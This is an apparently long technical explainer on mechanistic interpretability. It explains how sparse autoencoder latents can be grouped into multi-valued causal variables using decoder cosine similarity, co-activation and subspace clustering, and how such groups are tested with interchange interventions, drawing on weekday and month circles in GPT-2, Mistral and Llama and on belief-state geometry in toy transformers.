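# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into candidate causal variables: decoder geometry, co-activation and mutual exclusivity

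## From single features to variables with several values

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few recognisable parts, called features. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained network performs. A typical SAE has many thousands of features, and they tend to be narrow. One may respond to the word "Monday" and another to "Thursday". An explanation of how a model counts forward through the week, however, involves a single variable, the day, with seven possible values. To find such variables, researchers have to decide which features belong together and then test the grouping with experiments on the model.

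### What an SAE computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation and written x below. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the activation's coordinates, the neurons, make poor units of explanation because a single neuron tends to encode many concepts. An SAE relies on the idea that any one passage involves only a handful of the huge number of concepts found across all text. Its dictionary can therefore have far more entries than the activation has coordinates, provided that nearly all entries have a coefficient of zero on any given token.

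The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns x into a list of numbers z. In the standard form, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, write out in full,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big).$$

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b and b_enc are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry z_i is the activation of one latent, the SAE's basic unit. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents:

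$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b.$$

The vector d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. It has length one and stays the same for every input; only the activation z_i varies. A latent with activation 4.0 adds a vector of length 4 along its direction, and a latent with activation zero adds nothing.

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token. Neither objective refers to meaning. People or language models assign labels such as "Monday" afterwards, by reading the texts on which a latent is active and looking for what those texts share.

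The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. With e for the remaining error,

$$x = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b + e,$$

and e is often large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured 44 publicly released SAEs and found that they left between 5% and 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Even a good score can flatter. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B almost all of the variance lies along a single direction, and SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained there explained 99.96% of the total while missing 33% of everything outside that direction.

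The error e contains some information that the model uses. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, took cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name, replaced the activation at the city's token with an SAE's reconstruction, and repeated the questions. At layer 1, the best of four public SAEs preserved 95% of the answers, and the worst preserved at most 1%. An experiment that changes a few latents should therefore keep e in the activation, or the effect of removing e will be mixed with the effect of changing the latents.

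### Why a single latent is seldom the whole variable

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports clusters of latents in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B whose combined activity places the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and an SAE could in principle cover it with a few latents that are all active for every day, but the sparsity requirement discourages simultaneous activity. It favors giving each stretch of the circle its own latent, so that a token about Monday activates one latent and a token about Thursday activates another. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same incentive on an artificial circle, where SAEs could slightly lower their training loss by tiling the circle with more and sparser latents.

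Latents for weekdays follow this pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on it and found latents selective for particular days in each kind. Having one latent per value is usual but not universal, and they distinguish three regimes, which they call capture, shattering and dilution. For calendar years, most of their SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which switch on every ten years and so each cover several years. Makelov and colleagues saw the opposite, with a two-valued property split over many more than two latents, few of which had a clear meaning.

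Engels and colleagues also provide a task that shows why the difference between a value and a variable matters. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all seven days and intervals from one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The obvious explanation for a correct answer is a single rule: take the day, add the interval, and wrap round after Sunday. This rule needs "day of the week" as a single variable. Stated in terms of latents, it becomes a separate statement for each day's latent, and together these statements don't specify that exactly one of the seven days holds on each prompt.

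A causal variable is a quantity in a proposed high-level account of the model's computation, and it takes one of several values on each input. This account, called a causal model, consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from those before it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a version of school addition with a variable for the carry. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than ten, and 0 for 30 + 47.

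### Copying a variable from one input to another

A causal model can give the right answers even though the network may compute them another way. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as running a causal model on one input, the base, while fixing chosen variables to the values they would have on another input, the source. For example, if the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, fixing the carry to its source value of 0 makes the causal model return 32 instead of 42. The experimenter then runs the network on the base and replaces the part of its state thought to hold the carry with the value from the source run. If the network also returns 32, the causal model has passed the test for this pair of inputs.

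For a group G of SAE latents, the matching operation copies the group's activations from source to base:

$$x_{new} = x_{base} + \sum_{i \in G} \big(z_i(source) - z_i(base)\big)\, d_i.$$

Putting the earlier decomposition of x in place of x_base shows what changes and what does not:

$$x_{new} = \sum_{i \in G} z_i(source)\, d_i + \sum_{i \notin G} z_i(base)\, d_i + b + e_{base}.$$

The latents outside the group, the bias and the error keep their contributions from the base prompt. The model then runs its remaining layers on x_new, and the experimenter reads the output.

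Delisle and Tan use this edit with a multiplier in front of the sum. At a strength of 1, the edit is an exact copy. At 2, it doubles the change and becomes a form of steering, in which an experimenter pushes latents to levels that neither prompt produced. With one method of choosing five latents in GPT-2, the edit flipped the model's preference between a singular and a plural verb on about 9% of test prompts at strength 1 and about 49% at strength 2. Only the result at strength 1 is evidence about whether the latents, at their natural levels, encode the subject's grammatical number. The usual argument for interchange interventions over noise or fixed constants also relies on natural values. According to Mueller and colleagues, interchange interventions only give components values that they would actually take. In a group swap, this is true of each latent separately, but the mixture of base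 and source may still be a vector that the model never produces by itself.

A failed swap is also hard to interpret, because the base's error term and any other latents that hold the same information stay in place. Traces of the old value can therefore survive and pull the output back toward it. Engels and colleagues guarded against this in their weekday experiments (which edited a plane directly, without copying latents) by replacing everything outside the plane with its average over prompts. The position of the edit also matters. In the weekday task, the models copy the day to the last token at around layers 15 to 17, and from there on an edit at the day's own token has much less effect.

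### Monday and Thursday

In an invented example, the base prompt is "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is" and the source prompt is "TODAY IS THURSDAY. TOMORROW IS". At the day's token, the base has its Monday latent at 4.0, and the source has its Thursday latent at 3.5 and a latent for capital letters at 2.0. All other relevant latents are at zero. The proposed causal model has one variable, the day, and returns the next day in the base prompt's capitalization. With the source's day swapped in, it predicts "Friday".

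| Group | Vector added to the base activation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The seven weekday latents | −4.0 d_Mon + 3.5 d_Thu | Friday |
| Thursday latent missing | −4.0 d_Mon | no settled day |
| Monday latent missing | +3.5 d_Thu | Tuesday or Friday |
| Capital-letters latent added | −4.0 d_Mon + 3.5 d_Thu + 2.0 d_caps | FRIDAY |

Swapping the full group removes Monday and adds Thursday at its activation level in the source. The other five weekday latents are zero in both prompts, so swapping them has no effect here, but they matter for other pairs of prompts.

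The second and third rows show errors of omission. Omitting the Thursday latent reduces the edit to ablating the Monday latent, so the model has to continue a sentence about a day it no longer represents. Omitting the Monday latent instead leaves both days in the activation, Monday at 4.0 and Thursday at 3.5, and the answer depends on which one the later layers weigh more heavily. The last row shows an error of inclusion. The edit transfers the day correctly but also transfers the typography, so the output differs from what we would predict for a variable that encodes only the day.

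### Scoring a group over many pairs

One pair proves little, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy: the share of base and source pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For a variable V, a group G and a set P of pairs,

$$IIA = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(base,\,source) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{causal model's output with V swapped} = \text{network's output with G swapped}\,\big],$$

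where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues first discard every pair in which the model gets the base or the source prompt wrong without any intervention, since a causal model of correct answers has nothing to say about those.

The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Seven days give 42 ordered pairs of different days, and Thursday is the base or the source in 12 of them. A group without the Thursday latent could fail all 12, pass the other 30 and still score 71%. If the set also includes pairs with the same day as base and source, even an empty group passes those. Including the capital-letters latent doesn't lower the score if every prompt uses ordinary type, because its activation is then zero in both base and source. Wrongly included latents show up only when base and source differ in what those latents encode.

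The test as described cannot distinguish a group that encodes the day from one that encodes the finished answer, because swapping either would turn "Tuesday" into "Friday" in the example. Using different questions in the two prompts separates these cases. If the base asks for two days after Monday and the source for one day after Thursday, copying the day should give Saturday, whereas copying the answer should give Friday. Mueller and colleagues build their multiple-choice tests on this principle, with pairs that separate the position of the correct option from the letter printed beside it.

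Chaudhary and Geiger check for inclusion more directly by asking two questions after each swap. If a group encodes a city's country, copying it from Tokyo to Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan without changing its answer about Toronto's continent. They average the accuracy on the two questions. A group that copies everything scores well on the first question and badly on the second, and an empty group has the opposite result.

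### Signals for forming groups

A dictionary of 16,384 latents, a common size among released SAEs, contains about 134 million pairs and roughly 6 × 10²⁵ possible groups of seven, too many to search by trial and error. Supervised methods such as distributed alignment search avoid the grouping problem by learning new directions from pairs of inputs labelled with the expected output, but they need the variable in advance. Automatic grouping instead uses the decoder directions and the record of which latents are active on which tokens, both of which are available before anyone has named a variable. This information is observational, so a group formed from it is a hypothesis that must be tested with the swap. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out the same gap for single latents, which practitioners select by how their activations vary with a behaviour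 and then use to change that behaviour.

Researchers use five signals to group latents. Direction groups latents whose decoder directions are separated by a small angle. Shared subspace is a looser criterion that groups latents whose directions lie in, or jointly span, the same low-dimensional part of the activation space, even if no two directions are close. Co-activation groups latents that are active on the same tokens. Mutual exclusivity groups latents that are active together less often than their individual activation rates would predict, as we would expect of latents for Monday and Thursday if the two days are values of one variable. Decomposition trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and groups latents whose directions share a component.

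## Clustering by the angle between decoder directions: weekdays and months in GPT-2

Direction is the easiest of the five signals to use, because every released SAE includes its decoder directions and comparing two of them takes a single dot product. Each direction has length one, so the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the cosine of a random pair has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 between two latents is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 small by using this angle to search for groups of latents.

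### When several dimensions form one feature

They first defined a feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input in some set, and the feature is active on that set. A plane with latitude on one axis and longitude on the other fits this definition, although it is really two one-dimensional features. To exclude such cases, they called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, whose joint distribution is either separable or a mixture.

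A feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which they treat as independent even though every place name has both. A feature is a mixture if the inputs fall into two classes that never overlap and b is always zero in one of them, so that class needs fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. A circle with points spread all the way round is irreducible, because under any rotation a point's horizontal position limits its possible vertical positions, and no straight line holds more than a small share of the points.

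In the dog example, breed is a good causal variable with mutually exclusive values, but under this definition it counts as a collection of one-dimensional features. The search therefore targets variables whose values lie together on a shape, such as a circle, and by design excludes variables where each value has a direction perpendicular to the others.

The definition is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. In an appendix, they consider an alternative based on interventions, in which a subspace qualifies if copying its contents from any prompt in a set to any other always makes the model give the first prompt's answer. This test is very close to an interchange intervention. They did not use it because it requires a set of prompts for a particular task, and they wanted a search that could run before a task was chosen.

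### Why one feature's latents should have similar directions

Engels and colleagues link this definition to decoder directions by hypothesizing that each activation is a sum of a few irreducible features, each confined to its own low-dimensional subspace, and that any two of these subspaces are nearly perpendicular. If so, the decoder directions of latents that represent different features will have cosine similarities near zero.

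Latents that represent the same feature should behave differently. The sparsity penalty favours giving each stretch of a circle its own latent, so the SAE is likely to learn many directions in the circle's plane. If it learns enough of them, neighbouring directions must be separated by small angles.

Engels and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data in ten dimensions. Half the points lay on a circle in one plane, and the other half lay on a circle in a perpendicular plane. They trained an SAE with 64 latents, and the decoder directions of the latents that stayed in use lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other. Clustering these directions by angle recovered the two planes. The conditions were favourable because the planes were exactly perpendicular and they gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters.

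The simplest version of the clustering links every pair of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least a threshold T. It then returns the connected components, which are sets of latents joined by chains of links. Any two latents in different clusters therefore have a cosine below T. Engels and colleagues conclude that the subspaces of different clusters are approximately perpendicular, to within T.

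At high thresholds this conclusion is shaky. Their own appendix has a bound for the easier case in which all the directions, including those within a cluster, are nearly perpendicular. If no cosine exceeds δ in size and each subspace has at most m dimensions, unit vectors from two subspaces have a dot product of at most

$$\frac{\delta m}{1 - \delta m}.$$

For two-dimensional subspaces and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02. For δ = 0.5, the denominator is zero and the bound gives no limit. Deleting links below a threshold removes those with strongly negative cosines as well as those with small ones, so directions in different clusters can be nearly opposite rather than nearly perpendicular.

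### What a threshold of 0.5 keeps and loses

Engels and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral 7B, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose an SAE has one latent per weekday and the seven decoder directions are equally spaced around a circle. Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62. The cosine is −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart, such as Monday and Thursday. At this threshold, Monday therefore links only to Sunday and Tuesday.

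The clustering still returns all seven days, because each day links to the next. A rule that required every pair in a cluster to be similar would return at most two neighbouring days. If one latent is missing, the other six still form a chain and stay in one cluster. If two are missing, the cluster can split. Without Monday and Thursday, the algorithm returns Tuesday and Wednesday as one cluster and Friday, Saturday and Sunday as another.

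When a variable has fewer values, the angles between neighbouring decoder directions are wider. With six equally spaced directions, the cosine between neighbours is exactly at the threshold, and with five it is only 0.31. With three directions 120 degrees apart, it is −0.5, so the algorithm returns three isolated latents instead of a group.

A shared component can rescue them. Suppose each direction is the sum of a unit vector that differs between values and an offset of length c that all the values share, perpendicular to the circle's plane. After rescaling to length one, two directions whose value-specific parts are at angle θ have the cosine

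$$\cos = \frac{c^2 + \cos\theta}{c^2 + 1}.$$

| Number of values | Angle between neighbours | Cosine, no offset | Cosine, c = 1 | Cosine, c = 1.5 | Smallest c that gives 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0 |

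With two values, such as singular and plural or the carry in addition, the features link only if the shared part is at least 1.73 times as long as the part that distinguishes the values. For dog breeds with mutually perpendicular directions, the threshold is the same as in the row for four values, so they link only if the "dog" component is at least as long as the breed component.

The offset encodes what the values have in common, so any other latent with the same component will also join the cluster. A latent that is active for every value and lies exactly along the offset has a cosine of c/√(c² + 1) with each of them, which is 0.71 at c = 1. In the three-value case, it would be closer to every value than the values are to one another, and it would join all three into one cluster even when they could not link directly. The resulting cluster would contain the right latents plus one that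 doesn't indicate which value holds.

### Three circles among a thousand clusters

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used a public SAE with roughly 25,000 latents, trained on layer 7. They grouped its decoder directions into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of parts so that most of the strong links fall within them. The method assigns every latent to a cluster, so the average cluster had about 25 members.

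For Mistral 7B they trained their own SAEs on layers 8, 16 and 24, each with 65,536 latents, using over a billion tokens of text. Spectral clustering was difficult at this size, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, deleted links below 0.5 and took the connected components. On layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters with between 2 and 1,000 latents each. They then varied the number of neighbours and the similarity threshold, and checked how closely any resulting cluster matched the original weekday cluster. The number of neighbours made little difference. The weekday cluster survived over a fairly wide range of thresholds, between low values that merged everything into one cluster and high values that isolated every latent.

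The next step shows what a cluster represents. For a cluster C, they ran the SAE on a large body of text and kept only the cluster's part of the reconstruction,

$$r_C(x) = \sum_{i \in C} z_i\, d_i,$$

skipping tokens on which no member of C was active. This produces a cloud of points, one per token. They plotted it along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the cloud varies most, in descending order.

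In GPT-2, the clusters for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle with the values in order. The circles appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the latents were active, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone. All the values share a component along the cone's axis, like the offset in the table, so real weekday latents probably have higher cosines than the flat circle implies.

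Mistral's SAE gave circles for days and months but not for years. Its weekday circle had an extra region for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and its month circle included the seasons, with "winter" between December and January. These placements fit the calendar but are awkward for a causal variable, because "winter" covers several months, so a rule that can add four months to January has no value for it.

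Engels and colleagues found these clusters by inspecting about 500 of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and about 2,000 of the 2,700 in Mistral by eye. To test whether a computer could have found them, they turned the two parts of their definition into scores for GPT-2's clusters. Both scores use two-dimensional slices of the cloud.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation,

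$$S = \min_{R}\; I(a; b).$$

Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one coordinate from the other, and it is zero if they are independent. In practice, it was estimated at 1,000 angles from counts on a 40 by 40 grid. Despite the name, a high S means the cloud is hard to separate.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around any straight line,

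$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big).$$

Here f is a point in the cloud, v and c define the line, and ε sets the width of the band relative to the points' typical distance from the line. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and searched for the best line by gradient descent. They averaged each score over up to four slices (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) and ranked the clusters by S(1 − M).

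Out of 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With another way of combining the scores, they ranked 8th, 12th and 105th. The ranking would therefore have greatly shortened the search, although a researcher could easily have missed the months. It does not show what most of the other highly ranked clusters represent. Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some of them, and they were unsure why the whole search had found so few clear cases.

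The mixture index also penalises variables with few values. If every token activated its latent equally strongly, the seven weekdays would form the corners of a heptagon, and a band of this width could cover at most two of them, or 29% of the points if the days were equally frequent. Three values would form a triangle, and a band along one side would cover two of them, or 67%. A three-valued variable that passed the cosine threshold would therefore be at a large disadvantage in the ranking.

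An informal write-up, *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, describes an attempt to replace visual inspection with a score for holes in the point cloud. Spectral clustering with 1,000 clusters on a public GPT-2 SAE did not turn up the weekday or month cluster. The author suspected that the sample of a million tokens was too small, so this is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the search takes some care to repeat.

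### Editing the day in Mistral and Llama

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but can't do the weekday arithmetic. It correctly answered 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of 144 similar prompts about months, roughly what guessing would give. Engels and colleagues therefore ran their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 125 and 143 of the month prompts, and did not causally test the GPT-2 clusters.

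In the main experiment, Engels and colleagues obtained the edited plane from a linear probe rather than an SAE. At each layer, they collected the activations at the day's token across the prompts and reduced them to five principal components. They then fitted the probe to map these components to the day's ideal position on a circle, where day k is at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Fitting the probe therefore requires the correct day for every prompt.

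To change the day to Thursday, they moved the activation to the point in the plane where the probe reads exactly "Thursday" and set everything outside the plane to its average over prompts. With W for the five components, P for the probe, P⁺ for its pseudoinverse (which turns a position on the circle back into five coordinates) and x̄ for the average activation, the edit amounts to

$$x_{new} = \bar{x} + W^{T} P^{+}\big(\text{circle(Thursday)} - P W \bar{x}\big).$$

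No activation from a Thursday prompt appears in this formula. Only the label does.

They changed each weekday prompt to the six other days and each month prompt to the eleven other months, for a total of 294 and 1,584 edits per layer. For each edit, they subtracted the model's raw score (the logit) for the new correct answer from its score for the original answer. A negative average means that the new answer now scores higher on average. In early layers of both models, the circle edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation at that token with one from a prompt about the new day or month.

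Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than copying the top five principal components from the other prompt. That comparison is biased towards the circle, because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of the old day.

In a further experiment on layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the point to positions that no prompt produces. They tried 100 angles at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre and recorded which day the model rated most likely. They concluded that the angle encodes the day, as expected if the model treats the plane as one circular quantity.

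Engels and colleagues used the SAE cluster in a smaller experiment on Mistral's weekday task. They projected the task's activations onto the plane spanned by the second and third principal components of the layer 8 weekday cluster, and the activations again formed a circle. They then fitted a probe within this plane. The plane therefore came from the clustering, but the positions of the days within it still came from labelled prompts.

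| Plane used for the edit | Average logit difference at layer 8 | Same probe used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted by a probe at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| From the SAE cluster, with a probe inside it | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.01 means that the new answer is typically about seven times as probable as the old one, compared with about thirteen times for the fitted plane. Two layers earlier, the probe with the freely fitted plane no longer worked, but the one in the SAE plane still did. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the SAE found something more robust than the probe did.

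This is good evidence that the cluster points to a part of the activation that Mistral uses to work out the answer. But it is an incomplete test of the group, because nobody tried copying the cluster's latents from one prompt to another, which would also transfer their strength, the "weekend" region and anything else the cluster spans outside the plane. The average also covers all 49 prompts, including the 18 that Mistral gets wrong without any edit, and an average logit difference can hide pairs of days for which the edit fails.

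### Leaving most latents out

Spectral clustering assigns every latent to a cluster. Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024), in *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, instead used HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. It gradually relaxes the similarity required for grouping, tracks clusters as they form and merge, and keeps those that persist over a wide range of similarity levels. They used it to cluster decoder directions by cosine distance in SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small, from the same public collection that Engels and colleagues had used, and in SAEs with about 16,000 latents each for Gemma 2 2B.

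Most latents were classified as noise. In the best GPT-2 layer, layer 4, about 35% of latents joined a cluster. In Gemma, more than 90% were noise in every layer. These figures depend on the settings, but they suggest that the average spectral cluster contains many latents with no close neighbors.

One GPT-2 cluster, in layer 5, had eight latents, which responded to the days of the week and to "Yesterday". Their directions showed the same circular pattern as before. This cluster independently supports the weekday group, since it came from a different algorithm and a different layer. Like "weekend" in Mistral, "Yesterday" belongs to the topic but is not an eighth value, because it can refer to any of the seven days.

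Lim and colleagues describe several other clusters, which show that many different relations can produce a small angle. At the input to GPT-2's first layer, 17 latents responded to compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. The latents for each compass direction seem to correspond to different written forms, such as "northern" and "Northern". Copying this group from one prompt to another would probably transfer capitalization and grammatical form along with the direction, the same error as adding the capital-letters latent to the weekday group.

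A cluster of five latents in layer 5 responded to different uses of the word "side". Another, in layer 8, had eleven latents connected with cooking, including olive oil, baking times, quantities and punctuation. A single recipe can contain all of these, so although the latents share a topic, they are not alternative values of one variable. The decoder directions alone don't distinguish this cluster from the weekdays.

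The evidence that the clusters are interpretable is informal. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the tokens on which the latents were most active, asked it for descriptions, and presented clusters they found interesting. They report no score over all clusters, no comparison with random groups of latents and no interventions. Language models often find a theme when asked for one. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes a cluster whose top tokens were mostly the letter "E" at the start of documents, probably because of the small sample. Asked for the cluster's common theme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Truncated text beginnings", with a confidence of 8 out of 10.

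### How close the nearest neighbours are

If SAEs often covered a circle or another simple shape with a large number of latents, many decoder directions would be almost identical to another. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* tests this by measuring the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. In public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than they would be among random directions, but only a small fraction were extremely close.

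Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE that the researchers examined, which had about 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead, meaning that they were never active in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. The researchers had no explanation, but they wondered whether the SAE had begun to cover some underlying shape with latents until two came too close and one died during training. Such pairs are misleading for grouping because they have the highest cosines in the dictionary, even though swapping the dead latent has no effect.

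The scarcity of nearly parallel decoder directions is not evidence against groups like the weekdays. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, and neighbours on a circle would be that close only if about 26 latents were evenly spaced around it. With seven weekdays, neighbours would be 51 degrees apart.

The same measurement gave a different result in Inception-v1, an image model. A meaningful fraction of the latents in a 7,680-latent SAE had very close neighbours. Duplicates could explain this too, because the SAE's training penalty does little to prevent two latents from sharing one direction.

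Cosine clustering is harder in one of their artificial cases, where the data varied in length as well as direction, as the weekday cluster in GPT-2 does. The SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. For a plane, the likely solution is four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. The cosines between them are 0 or −1, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave all four isolated, even though together they describe the whole plane.

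Engels and colleagues suggested improving the links by using the larger of the cosine and Jaccard similarities. For activity, the Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. This could connect the latents of perpendicular axes, which are often active together, but it would do little to connect the latents for Monday and Thursday. Later studies give more weight to activity. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosine failed to separate latents for colours, days and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* uses co-activation to map families of related latents.

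## Clustering by shared subspace: belief states and multidimensional features

The shared-subspace criterion requires only that the latents' decoder directions lie in or near one low-dimensional subspace. It can therefore group latents that a cosine threshold isolates, such as the four at the ends of two perpendicular axes.

This criterion is uninformative for very small groups. Any two directions lie in a common plane, so a latent for plural nouns and a latent for recipes would pass as easily as latents for singular and plural. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three directions are very unlikely to lie in one plane by chance. A group therefore provides evidence only when it has more latents than its subspace has dimensions, which never happens if the values' directions are all perpendicular to each other, as in the dog-breed example.

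### K-subspace clustering

K-subspace clustering applies the criterion to a whole dictionary. It resembles k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, but uses subspaces instead of centres. The user chooses the number of subspaces and their dimensions, and supplies a starting guess for each subspace.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps, which *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* (2017) describes. In the assignment step, each direction joins the subspace that leaves the smallest residual, which is the part of the direction that sticks out of the subspace. If the columns of U_c are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace c, the squared residual of decoder direction d_i is

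$$\|d_i - U_c U_c^{T} d_i\|^2 = 1 - \|U_c^{T} d_i\|^2.$$

In the refitting step, principal component analysis (PCA) replaces each subspace with the one that fits its current members best. The new U_c consists of the leading eigenvectors of

$$\sum_{i \in c} d_i\, d_i^{T}.$$

Neither step can increase the total residual, and the algorithm stops when no direction changes cluster. Every subspace passes through the origin, so an offset that all the values share takes up a dimension of its own.

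Suppose six decoder directions lie in a four-dimensional space. Three of them, a₁, a₂ and a₃, are 120 degrees apart in one plane, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 120 degrees apart in a perpendicular plane. The cosines are −0.5 within a plane and 0 between planes. A cosine threshold of 0.5 puts each latent in its own cluster, and a lower threshold is worse, because it links latents from different planes before it links latents from the same plane. K-subspace clustering with two planes can separate the two groups perfectly, but only from a suitable initialization.

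| Starting clusters | Planes after refitting | Next assignment | Final total squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ a₂ a₃ b₁ and b₂ b₃ | The two true planes | b₁ joins the other b's | 0 |
| a₁ a₂ b₁ and a₃ b₂ b₃ | Each has one axis from each true plane | No latent moves | 1 |

From the second start, every direction is already in the cluster whose plane fits it better, so the algorithm stops with the wrong answer. *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* explains that the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a local minimum and that its output depends heavily on where it starts.

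According to *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering* (2022), the method also generally assumes that the user knows the subspaces' dimensions beforehand, which is impractical in applications. *A Unifying Family of Data-Adaptive Partitioning Algorithms* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with two planes and a line, the method missed the true clusters when given the wrong number of subspaces and the wrong dimensions. For an SAE, both the number of subspaces and their dimensions are unknown.

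### Belief states in a toy model

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used k-subspace clustering to look for belief states. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits tokens that depend on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can assign a probability to each possibility, and these probabilities make up the belief state. With three hidden states, they might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Since they sum to one, they locate a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. A simplex generalizes this triangle to any number of corners. Earlier experiments had found such simplexes inside small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models.

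A belief state is an unusual causal variable because its natural values include mixtures. For example, "probably Monday, possibly Tuesday" would be a valid value, on the edge between the Monday and Tuesday corners of the probability simplex.

Levinson first tested the method on toy data with a known structure, which combined five independent processes. Three were hidden Markov models with three states each, so their belief states form triangles. The other two came from a generalised family whose internal states lie on a sphere, which has no corners. Each token encoded one emission from every process, which gave a vocabulary of 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 tokens. A three-layer transformer learned to predict the next token with 7.1% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

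Levinson then trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents on each layer, keeping between 3 and 25 latents active per token, and clustered their decoder directions. Levinson fitted each cluster's part of the reconstruction with AANet, a neural network that expresses points as weighted averages of a few learned corners, and set the number of corners where adding more stopped reducing the error by much. For the clusters matching the hidden Markov models, this number was consistently three, which is correct.

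The best run used layer 1, six clusters and an SAE with 12 active latents. Five clusters each matched a different process, and the sixth was noise. A linear regression from the clusters to the true belief states explained 89%, 72% and 31% of the variance for the three hidden Markov models, and 58% and 55% for the other two processes. The mean R² was 0.61.

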